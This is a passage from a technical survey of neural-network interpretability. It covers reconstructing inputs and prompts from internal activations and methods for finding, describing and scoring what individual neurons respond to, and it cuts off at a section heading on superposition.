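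Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals intermediate concepts more reliably than the other two lenses, but caution that the result is preliminary. Filtering can move the expected word into the top ten without improving the underlying map, so swaps and ablations would be a better test of the new lens than its word lists.

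## Reconstructing inputs from internal activations

Inversion starts from a set of activations and searches for an input that would produce them, whereas attribution divides an output among the parts of a known input. If only one input fits, the activations contain all the information in it, but if many fit, the network has lost the differences between them by that layer.

Both cases occur in the small network with h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2). If both activations are 2, then x1 − x2 = 2 and x1 + x2 = 4, so the input must be (3, 1). If h1 is 0 and h2 is 2, the inputs still add up to 4, but we know only that x1 is no larger than x2. If both inputs must be between 0 and 3, every point on the line segment from (2, 2) to (1, 3) produces these activations.

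Large networks have too many cases to solve by hand, so researchers hold the weights fixed and use gradients to adjust the input, reducing the mismatch between its activations and the target. Suppose the target activations are (2, 2) and the search starts at the input (2, 1), where both activations are 1. The squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, and its gradient with respect to the input is (−4, 0). Moving against the gradient by a quarter of its size changes the input to (3, 1), where the error is zero. Activation maximization uses the same kind of search to raise one neuron's activation instead of matching a whole set.

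### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which each neuron receives the whole output of the layer below. Starting from random noise, they looked for the image x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ · R₁(x) + λ₂ · R₂(x)

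Here Φ₀ is the list of activations to match and Φ(x) is the list that x produces, so the first term is the matching error. The other two terms penalize unnatural images, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂. R₁ sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, which discourages extreme brightness. R₂ sums the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which favors smooth images.

When several inputs produce the same activations, the penalties determine which one the search favors. In the small network, suppose the original input was (1, 3), so the target is (0, 2). A smoothness penalty of (x1 − x2)² would lead the search to (2, 2), which matches the target perfectly, but its two pixels are equally bright only because of the penalty.

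Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs and measured how far each reconstruction's activations were from the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs' activations. The error rarely exceeded 20 percent, and for the 1,000 category scores it was 8.5 percent. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like the original photographs but became blurrier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in a different arrangement. The reconstruction of one flamingo photograph showed several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The deep layers had therefore preserved what was in the picture better than where it was or how often it appeared.

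With a much weaker smoothness penalty, the error for the category scores fell to 5.3 percent, but the images barely resembled photographs. Much of the natural look of reconstructions from deep layers therefore comes from the penalty. A low error shows only that the network computes nearly the same activations for the original image and its reconstruction.

### Training a decoder

The alternative is to train a second network, a decoder, to predict the image from the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained one for each layer of AlexNet. Training minimized the squared error in the pixels, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is an average:

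decoder(Φ₀) = average of all natural images x with Φ(x) = Φ₀

Common images count for more in this average than rare ones. If all inputs that fit (0, 2) in the small network were equally common, the ideal decoder would return the midpoint, (1.5, 2.5). If nearly all of them were close to (1, 3), it would return something close to (1, 3). Details that vary among the fitting images blur together, so the blur shows which details the activations don't determine. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the decoders' overly smooth pictures to this averaging.

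The images the decoders reconstructed from the convolutional layers were close to the originals. The error roughly doubled from the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one, but the color and rough position of objects could still be recovered from the category scores. Most of this information was in the low scores. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest scores to zero, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. In the first two fully connected layers, knowing which neurons were on was almost enough to reconstruct the image, without their exact activations.

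This seems to contradict the earlier results, where the search failed to recover color and position from the deep layers. The likely explanation is that images with different colors can have very similar activations. The search can return any of these images, while a decoder can learn from many examples which small differences in activation correspond to which color.

A decoder also adds information it learned in training. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from grayscale photographs. The descriptions contained no color, but the decoders often gave grass and sky the right color, and sometimes gave objects the wrong color. Decoders for AlexNet's fully connected layers also produced somewhat realistic pictures from random activations. A plausible color in a reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain it. A better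 test used a photograph of a red apple and copies recolored green and blue. The decoder recovered each apple's color from the category scores, which it could not have done by always giving apples their usual color.

To find out why the deep layers had lost detail, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's own layers to help with reconstruction. The reconstructions became almost perfect for the last convolutional layer and much better for the fully connected ones. So the layers could hold more detail, and training for classification had made them discard it.

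### Different prompts, different states

A prompt is easier to identify than a photograph because it consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a limit on length, the list of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer language model almost surely has a different internal state for every prompt on this list. If r(s) is the final state at the last token of prompt s, then with probability one

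s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A function with this property is called injective. The probability refers to the random choice of the model's starting weights.

The theorem assumes that these weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and that training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. It also requires every component to be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The ReLU is not real-analytic because it has a kink at zero, and neither is quantization, which rounds numbers to a few allowed values. The activation functions of all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed are real-analytic.

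The small network shows why smoothness helps. With ReLU, the inputs (2, 2) and (1, 3) had the same activations. If we replace each ReLU with the SiLU function, z · σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, h1 is 0 for the first input and about −0.24 for the second. Different inputs can still have the same activations. For example, a tiny adjustment to (1.63, 2.37) would give it exactly the same activations as (1, 3). But two inputs from a list chosen in advance would match only if the weights had particular exact values.

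The proof makes this precise in four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. Find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, let only the embeddings reach the final state. If they differ earlier, set an attention unit to copy information from the first position where they differ. The distance is then not zero for all weights.
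3. Random starting weights have no chance of landing in a set with no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same is true for all pairs together.
4. A gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. Training therefore doesn't bring the weights into the forbidden set either.

Someone could still build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so no real model meets the assumptions exactly. Von Strauss (2025) adds in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the theory doesn't cover low-precision training or the clipping of weights or gradients. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between two states, so they could differ by too little for a computer to record.

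Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs in several models. They found no collisions, meaning no two states were closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. None of the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model, collided.

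Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations in Llama 3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all prompts, but together with the theorem they make it very unlikely that two ordinary prompts share a state at normal precision.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

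A state belongs to only one prompt, but finding that prompt requires a separate method. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds it using the states at every position of one layer, not just the last position. It relies on each state depending only on the tokens up to its position.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "ab". SIPIT first runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares the results with the first recorded state. Only "a" matches. SIPIT then runs the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" matches the second recorded state. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T · V tests, whereas there are V^T possible prompts. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million tests. The method also tolerates errors in the recorded states, as long as each error is less than half the distance between the two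 closest candidates.

SIPIT uses gradients to reduce the number of tokens it tests. It keeps a trial embedding, which need not belong to any real token, and adjusts it to bring the model's state closer to the recorded one. It then tests the token whose embedding is nearest. If that token doesn't match, SIPIT adjusts the trial embedding again and tests another.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. A tenth of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. SIPIT also recovered every token of 10-token prompts from models with weights rounded to 4 bits, taking 112 seconds for Mistral 7B and 549 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large. In both cases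 it tested less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary on average. No efficient exact method is known that needs only the last state, although the theorem implies that this state identifies the prompt.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower variant on GPT-2 Small. It adjusts the trial embedding until the match is good or the steps run out, and only then tests the nearest real tokens. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, the rate rose to 97.5 percent. They also compared it with SIPIT on the same 100 prompts:

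| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |
| Variant with 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| Variant with 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |

When recovery failed, the right token was usually just outside the set of candidates, so the failures don't contradict the theorem. They were most common for words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close to many others. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover. A wrong token makes the model's state differ from the recorded one, and the mismatch carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones, so someone who doesn't know the original text can tell whether a recovery succeeded.

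Input reconstruction matters for privacy because companies may store internal states or send them between computers. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat these states like the user's text. Bell (2026) reports in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* that adding noise is a poor defense. None of the 1,536 noise settings tested kept the states moderately useful while giving moderate protection against an attacker who knew the noise distribution.

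### Inputs with nearly the same activation

Exact recovery says little about what an activation represents, since it returns the whole prompt every time. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore collect many inputs with nearly the same activation and look at what they have in common. For an activation z, the set is

{ x : distance between f(x) and z ≤ ε }

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces and ε is a threshold the researcher chooses. In the small network with SiLU, the activations for (2, 2) and (1, 3) are about 0.24 apart. With a threshold of 0.3 both inputs belong to the same set, and with a threshold of 0.1 they don't. The reason for a threshold is that later parts of a network can more easily pick up a large difference than a very small one.

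Listing all inputs is impossible, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate candidates from the activation. They then run each candidate through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the original one. This check keeps wrong inputs out of the set, but the decoder can still miss inputs that belong there, which would make the activation look more specific than it is. To guard against this, they construct inputs that would disprove their interpretation and check that these fall outside the set.

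The first model was a two-layer transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it answers 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. In one example, the letter to count was "g", which occurred three times. Before the first MLP layer, inputs with four g's had activations about as close to the example's as inputs with three. After that layer, only inputs with three g's had similar activations. In the second layer, at the colon, inputs with three c's or three m's also had similar activations, so the activation still encoded the count but hardly depended on the letter. Patching in activations from altered inputs confirmed that the count traveled along this path.

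A similar analysis of a model that adds three-digit numbers found that all of its errors came from not consistently passing a carry from the ones column on to the hundreds. In GPT-2 Small, Huang and colleagues examined 26 attention units that other researchers had linked to naming the right person at the end of a sentence. If the text mentions Mary and John and then has John handing someone a drink, the next word should be "Mary". Their interpretations differed from the earlier ones for only three units. This is good evidence that the method works where the answer is roughly known. The method is less certain to work elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted the threshold until the sets showed coherent concepts, and the largest model they tried had 1.5 billion parameters.

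### Information that is present but unused

A network can preserve information that has no effect on its output. Suppose the small network's output were 2·h1 instead of 2·h1 − h2. The activations (2, 2) would still identify the input as (3, 1), but the output would depend only on the difference between x1 and x2. Their sum would still be recoverable from h2 but would not affect the output.

The theorem applies to a language model even at its random starting weights. An untrained model's state identifies the prompt just as a trained model's does, so recovering a prompt can't show that the model understood or used it.

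The same caution applies to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from internal states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use". If a state contains the whole prompt, it also contains every property of the prompt. A successful probe then shows that a property is easy to read from the state as well as present in it, but doesn't show that the network uses it.

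*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model chose the wrong answer from several candidates. In one setting, a probe on the last layer still found the correct answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance, which shows that the information had reached that layer but had not determined the output.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests whether transformers that process nested brackets use the information that probes can decode from their internal states. Probes could decode the nesting depth, distances within the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

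## Finding and describing what makes a neuron respond

Inversion searches for inputs that match a whole set of activations. To learn what a single neuron responds to, researchers usually go through a collection of existing inputs and look at those with the highest activation. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and record the neuron's activation on every item. For a channel in an image network, this is usually its highest activation anywhere in the picture. In a language model, there is one activation per token.
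2. Rank the items and keep the first ten or twenty. These are the neuron's top-activating examples.
3. Look for what the examples have in common and write it down as a guess.
4. Test the guess on new inputs, including near misses that should leave the neuron inactive.
5. Ablate the neuron and check whether the output changes in the way the guess predicts.

The first three steps take little effort and often produce a convincing pattern, but the pattern may be too narrow. If the roundest things in a collection of photographs are car wheels, a neuron that responds to any circle will have wheels as its top-activating examples. Testing it on pictures of plates and coins would show that it isn't specific to wheels.

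### Matching neurons with labeled concepts

Judging examples by eye is slow, and different people see different patterns. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead compared every channel of an image classifier with a fixed list of concepts. They merged several collections of labeled pictures into one, called Broden. Its labels mark the pixels that belong to hundreds of objects and object parts, as well as to materials and colors. Labels for scenes and textures apply to whole pictures.

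For each channel, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the picture and marked the area above the threshold. The score for a concept is the overlap between this area and the concept's pixels, known as intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

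Both counts cover all pictures with labels of the relevant kind. A channel qualifies as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a channel's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The two areas together cover 3,800 pixels, so the score is 200/3,800 = 0.053. The channel counts as a lamp detector, although 80 percent of its marked area lies outside lamps. This is a lenient standard, but Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

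Raters also judged whether the labels fit the channels of a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places. For each channel, they saw 15 pictures with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. Among the channels of the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect. The method can't find a concept missing from its list, and it may choose a similar one instead. For one channel, it chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

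Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels match recognizable concepts better than random mixtures of channels do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, because a network that first reversed it would classify every picture exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so training had lined up many recognizable concepts with individual channels in this network.

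### A neuron for sentiment

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for a neuron that responds to it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one character at a time and keeps a running summary of it, in this case 4,096 numbers. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favorable.

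The researchers then trained simple classifiers to judge sentiment from the summary, with a penalty for relying on many numbers. When they inspected the classifiers' weights, one unit stood out. On a separate set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 percent correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit's values across all the reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative, so the pattern did not depend on a few extreme examples.

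Radford and colleagues tested the unit's effect on the output by fixing its value at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 the reviews were favorable, and at −1 they were mostly complaints, though some of these contained a favorable sentence. The unit therefore has both a clear meaning and a clear causal role. This is an unusually easy case, because nearly every product review expresses sentiment throughout, which helps to predict the text that follows.

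### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One responds to photographs of spiders, to pictures of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to human faces hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text.

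Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they examined synthesized images, the pictures that activated it most, and the English words that did so when rendered as images. They judged 76 percent of the neurons interpretable, plus or minus 12 points. Another 18 percent responded to several unrelated things that each made sense, and 6 percent remained unexplained. The researchers made these judgments themselves, so the percentages measure how often they could find a pattern and don't establish that the patterns were correct.

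A list of neurons leaves out much of what a model can recognize. CLIP can often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighborhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information is spread over many neurons.

### Beyond the strongest examples

A neuron's strongest activations are rare, and it may respond to other things at ordinary strength. Goh and colleagues examined one CLIP neuron across its whole range, from the most negative activation to the most positive. They divided this range into equal intervals and collected a fixed number of pictures from each, about 650 in all. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing the activations.

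More than 90 percent of the pictures that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations from zero had to do with Donald Trump. Pictures of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less strongly. The sample contained only four pictures about civil rights and gay rights, all with negative activations, so the researchers collected 20 more through an image search, and these also had negative activations. The top-activating examples alone would have shown only Trump. Goh and colleagues also note that some neurons behave very differently at medium activations than at strong ones.

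Even a sample from a neuron's whole range of activations can fail to show what the neuron misses. For example, in a set of a million pictures, 1,000 of which show a violin, a neuron might respond strongly to 100 of the violins and to 5 other pictures. It looks like an excellent violin detector because about 95 percent of its strong responses are to violins, but it misses the other 900. Those have activations near zero and make up less than 0.1 percent of the pictures with such activations, so a sample of these pictures will probably contain no violins. To find the missed violins, researchers have to start from the concept, collect pictures of violins and measure the neuron's activations.

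Evaluating a description therefore requires measuring both how many of the inputs that strongly activate the neuron fit the description, and how many of the inputs that fit the description activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that a common evaluation method, in which people judge whether a description fits the top-activating examples, measures only the first.

Another way to choose examples is to ask which ones best represent a whole collection. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, developed a method that selects typical items, called prototypes, along with "criticisms", items that the prototypes represent poorly. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides with the same title, gives the score that a set of m prototypes from n items should maximize:

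score = 2/(n·m) · (similarity of all items to all prototypes) − 1/m² · (similarity of all prototypes to one another)

Each bracket is a sum over pairs. The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many items, and the second penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. Suppose we have ten pictures of apples, four red, four green and two yellow. Let the similarity be 1 for two apples of the same color and 0 otherwise. Two red prototypes score 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while a red and a green one score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the highest score any two prototypes can get. A yellow apple is then the best criticism, because a fifth of the pictures are yellow but neither prototype is. If we ranked the same pictures by the activation of a neuron that responds to red, the top pictures would all be red apples.

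In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, people sorted pictures of animals by breed or species. They got 87.5 percent right after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes only and 55 percent with a random sample of the same size. This is weak evidence because only four people took part and their results varied widely. The prototypes and criticisms were chosen to summarize a dataset rather than a neuron, but the same method could be applied to the inputs that activate a neuron.

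### Different datasets, different meanings

A neuron's top-activating examples depend on the dataset searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Its top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on a particular date, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

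The same thing can happen with a neuron as simple as h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) from the small network. In a collection consisting of (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), the activation rises from 0 to 3, and the neuron seems to respond to a bright first pixel. In another consisting of (3, 0), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (3, 3), the activation falls from 3 to 0, and the neuron seems to respond to a dark second pixel. Each guess fits its own collection perfectly but fails on the other, because the neuron computes the difference between the two pixels and each collection varies only one.

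Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons, 33 random directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) and 29 random sets of sentences. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the neurons, 82 percent of the random directions and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

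They explain the illusion by the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content have similar internal states, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to lie close together and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy separate regions, so the farthest sentences in one have little to do with those in another. Within any one dataset, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in roughly a quarter of the cases tested, but only 7.4 percent of cases showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

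Random directions in BERT did as well as the neurons, whereas random mixtures in AlexNet lost most of their meaning. One likely reason is that "neuron" refers to different things in the two cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single numbers in BERT's final state for a sentence, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. No activation function acts on those numbers individually, so they have no special status. Arora and colleagues made the same argument about the output of MLP layers. The warning about datasets still applies to hidden units, since no collection of text covers everything a neuron might respond to. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every guess on several datasets.

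### What a neuron contributes

A neuron's top-activating examples don't show what the rest of the network does with its activation. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Its top examples would be the same in either case.

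In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. One pair in layer 29 makes the word "fraction" less likely. Ablating the pair raised the probability that "fractions" would follow "we could conceivably give" from 21 to 74 percent. Someone who assumed that neurons promote whatever the examples that activate them are about would wrongly conclude that this pair makes the word more likely.

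A neuron can contribute to a prediction even if ablating it has almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, each in a different layer, that favor words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost nothing, because the others still pushed the prediction in the same direction. But when they set all six to zero after "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". When they instead kept these six and four neurons that are nearly always active, and removed the other neurons in the same layers, most predictions hardly changed.

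Some researchers choose neurons from the start by how much they contribute to the model's output. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) ranks neurons by a gradient-based estimate of how much each adds to an image caption, then identifies the words that the neurons' output weights promote. *ADAG* (2026) separately describes the tokens that activate a group of neurons and the tokens that the group promotes or suppresses.

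### Descriptions written by a language model

No team of people can inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023 OpenAI therefore used GPT-4, then its best model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Each description took three steps:

1. GPT-4 received five of the neuron's top-activating excerpts, each 64 tokens long according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), with the activation at every token, and wrote a short description.
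2. In a separate run, GPT-4 saw only the description and some other excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. This is called simulation.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

With a for the actual activation at a token, p for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens, the correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

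It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the description is "days of the week":

| Token | See | you | Monday | or | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The averages are 3 and 4, the upper sum is 90, and the two lower sums are 80 and 120. The score is 90/√9,600, or 0.92. If the neuron didn't respond to "Friday" at all, the score would fall to 0.61. But if the test sentence were "See you Monday or sooner", the score for that neuron would be a perfect 1, because the sentence doesn't include "Friday", the word where the error would show.

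OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Scores were higher when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. Some descriptions may also score poorly because no short phrase can describe the neuron. These results are for two old models, but they still matter because later work adopted the procedure and the score.

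### False positives, false negatives and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that, by their count, had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

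On average, a neuron responded to 64 percent of the inputs that fit its description, and the description covered 50 percent of the inputs that activated the neuron. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into one measure. Its correlation with OpenAI's score was −0.1, so among these 300 descriptions, those with higher scores were not generally better.

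This test is strict in one way, because it counts any activation above zero as a response, whereas OpenAI's score depends mostly on strong activations. But when Huang and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each description, the combined measure improved only from 0.56 to 0.60.

They trace the gap to the excerpts behind OpenAI's score, which were five top-activating ones and five random ones. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", and the error shows up only if "2001" happens to be in one of the random excerpts. If it occurs in a share q of all excerpts, the chance is

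1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

For a word that appears in one in 1,000 excerpts, that is about 0.5 percent, so researchers have to look for near misses deliberately.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons with a matching causal role. GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If neurons chosen by their descriptions carry the location, copying their activations from a prompt about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. On this and similar tasks, neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though those whose descriptions mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the relevant words had a far larger effect, so suitable neurons existed but the descriptions did not identify them.

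No single neuron changed the answer in these tests, which is not surprising given the six neurons for "an". The result doesn't hold for every model, since Arora and colleagues later redirected answers about capitals using one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ordinary language is part of the problem. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". A description such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't specify whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better.

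### Describers that run experiments

One response to these failures was to let the describing model do the fourth step and test its guess on new inputs. MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for neurons in image networks. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), which still uses MAIA, the agent can look at top-activating photographs, generate pictures from a text prompt, edit existing pictures and measure the neuron's activation for any of them. It writes small programs that combine these tools and revises its guess after each result, for up to 25 rounds. If its guess is that the neuron responds to dogs in the snow, it can remove the snow from a picture and measure the activation again.

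Such experiments are expensive. To compare describers, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran most methods on every neuron in one layer of each of two networks, 2,048 neurons in one and 3,072 in the other, but ran MAIA on only 100 neurons in each. SAIA, a successor to MAIA described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), can base later experiments on the results of earlier ones.

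For language models, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write descriptions and to simulate activations, whereas OpenAI had used a general-purpose model for both. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to describe neurons with more than one meaning, but still scores descriptions by the correlation between simulated and actual activations. *LINE* (2026) uses the same score for image networks, with a model that judges how well each picture fits the description. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) objects that simulation relies on another opaque model, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at guessing rather than a good description.

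### How far to trust the scores

Simulation is slow because a model must predict an activation for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced tests that need less computation. In detection, a model uses the description to predict which texts activate the neuron. In fuzzing, the model gets texts with some tokens marked and determines whether those tokens fit the description. Intervention scoring changes the activation and checks whether the description fits the effect on the output. Researchers have mostly applied these tests to sparse-autoencoder features, but they work the same way for neurons.

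van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable the scores are. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models several times, changing one thing at a time: the body of text, the random sample drawn from it, the model that wrote the description, or the wording. Average scores stayed much the same, but the scores of individual features did not. With a new random sample from the same text, the features that had scored highest in simulation or detection were no more likely than chance to score highest again. Rewording the description hardly affected simulation scores, which is a good sign, but fuzzing scores were unreliable under every change. A claim that one particular feature or neuron is well described therefore needs more than one sample of text behind it.

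Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that several public test sets have a more basic problem, because one can score well on them without the description. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features, stores thousands of fuzzing results. In texts that activate the feature, its software marks only the strongly active tokens. In the other texts, it marks random tokens, and it marks more of them because it sets their number by counting weakly active tokens too. A rule that only compared the number of marks was right for 90.2 percent of the texts from 500 features of GPT-2 Small, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 84.4 percent for the language models that read the descriptions.

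OpenAI's data from 2023 has a similar flaw. The files list the five top-activating excerpts before the five random ones, so a predictor can get a positive correlation by guessing higher activations for every token in the first five. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a rule based on this order reached an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4, which had the descriptions, reached 0.160. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, which inflates its score, but the result still shows that a score means little without such a comparison.

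The descriptions do carry some information, however. Chen built a fairer test for 49 features, using passages cut at random points so that their layout gave no clues. Simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real ones when the simulator was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Chen also did not find that the flaws change how features rank against each other. The choice of comparison matters for newer neuron descriptions too. Tigges and colleagues used such descriptions to predict, with 95 percent accuracy, whether a neuron would activate, but the comparison was with random text, and near misses are harder to tell apart.

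## Whether single neurons are the right units to study

A description of a neuron can fail because the describer missed the pattern, or because the neuron has no single pattern. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, even perfect descriptions of them would list unrelated things, and researchers would do better to study another unit. Much of the field reached that conclusion in the early 2020s, but several groups reopened the question in 2026.

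### Cats, cars and superposition

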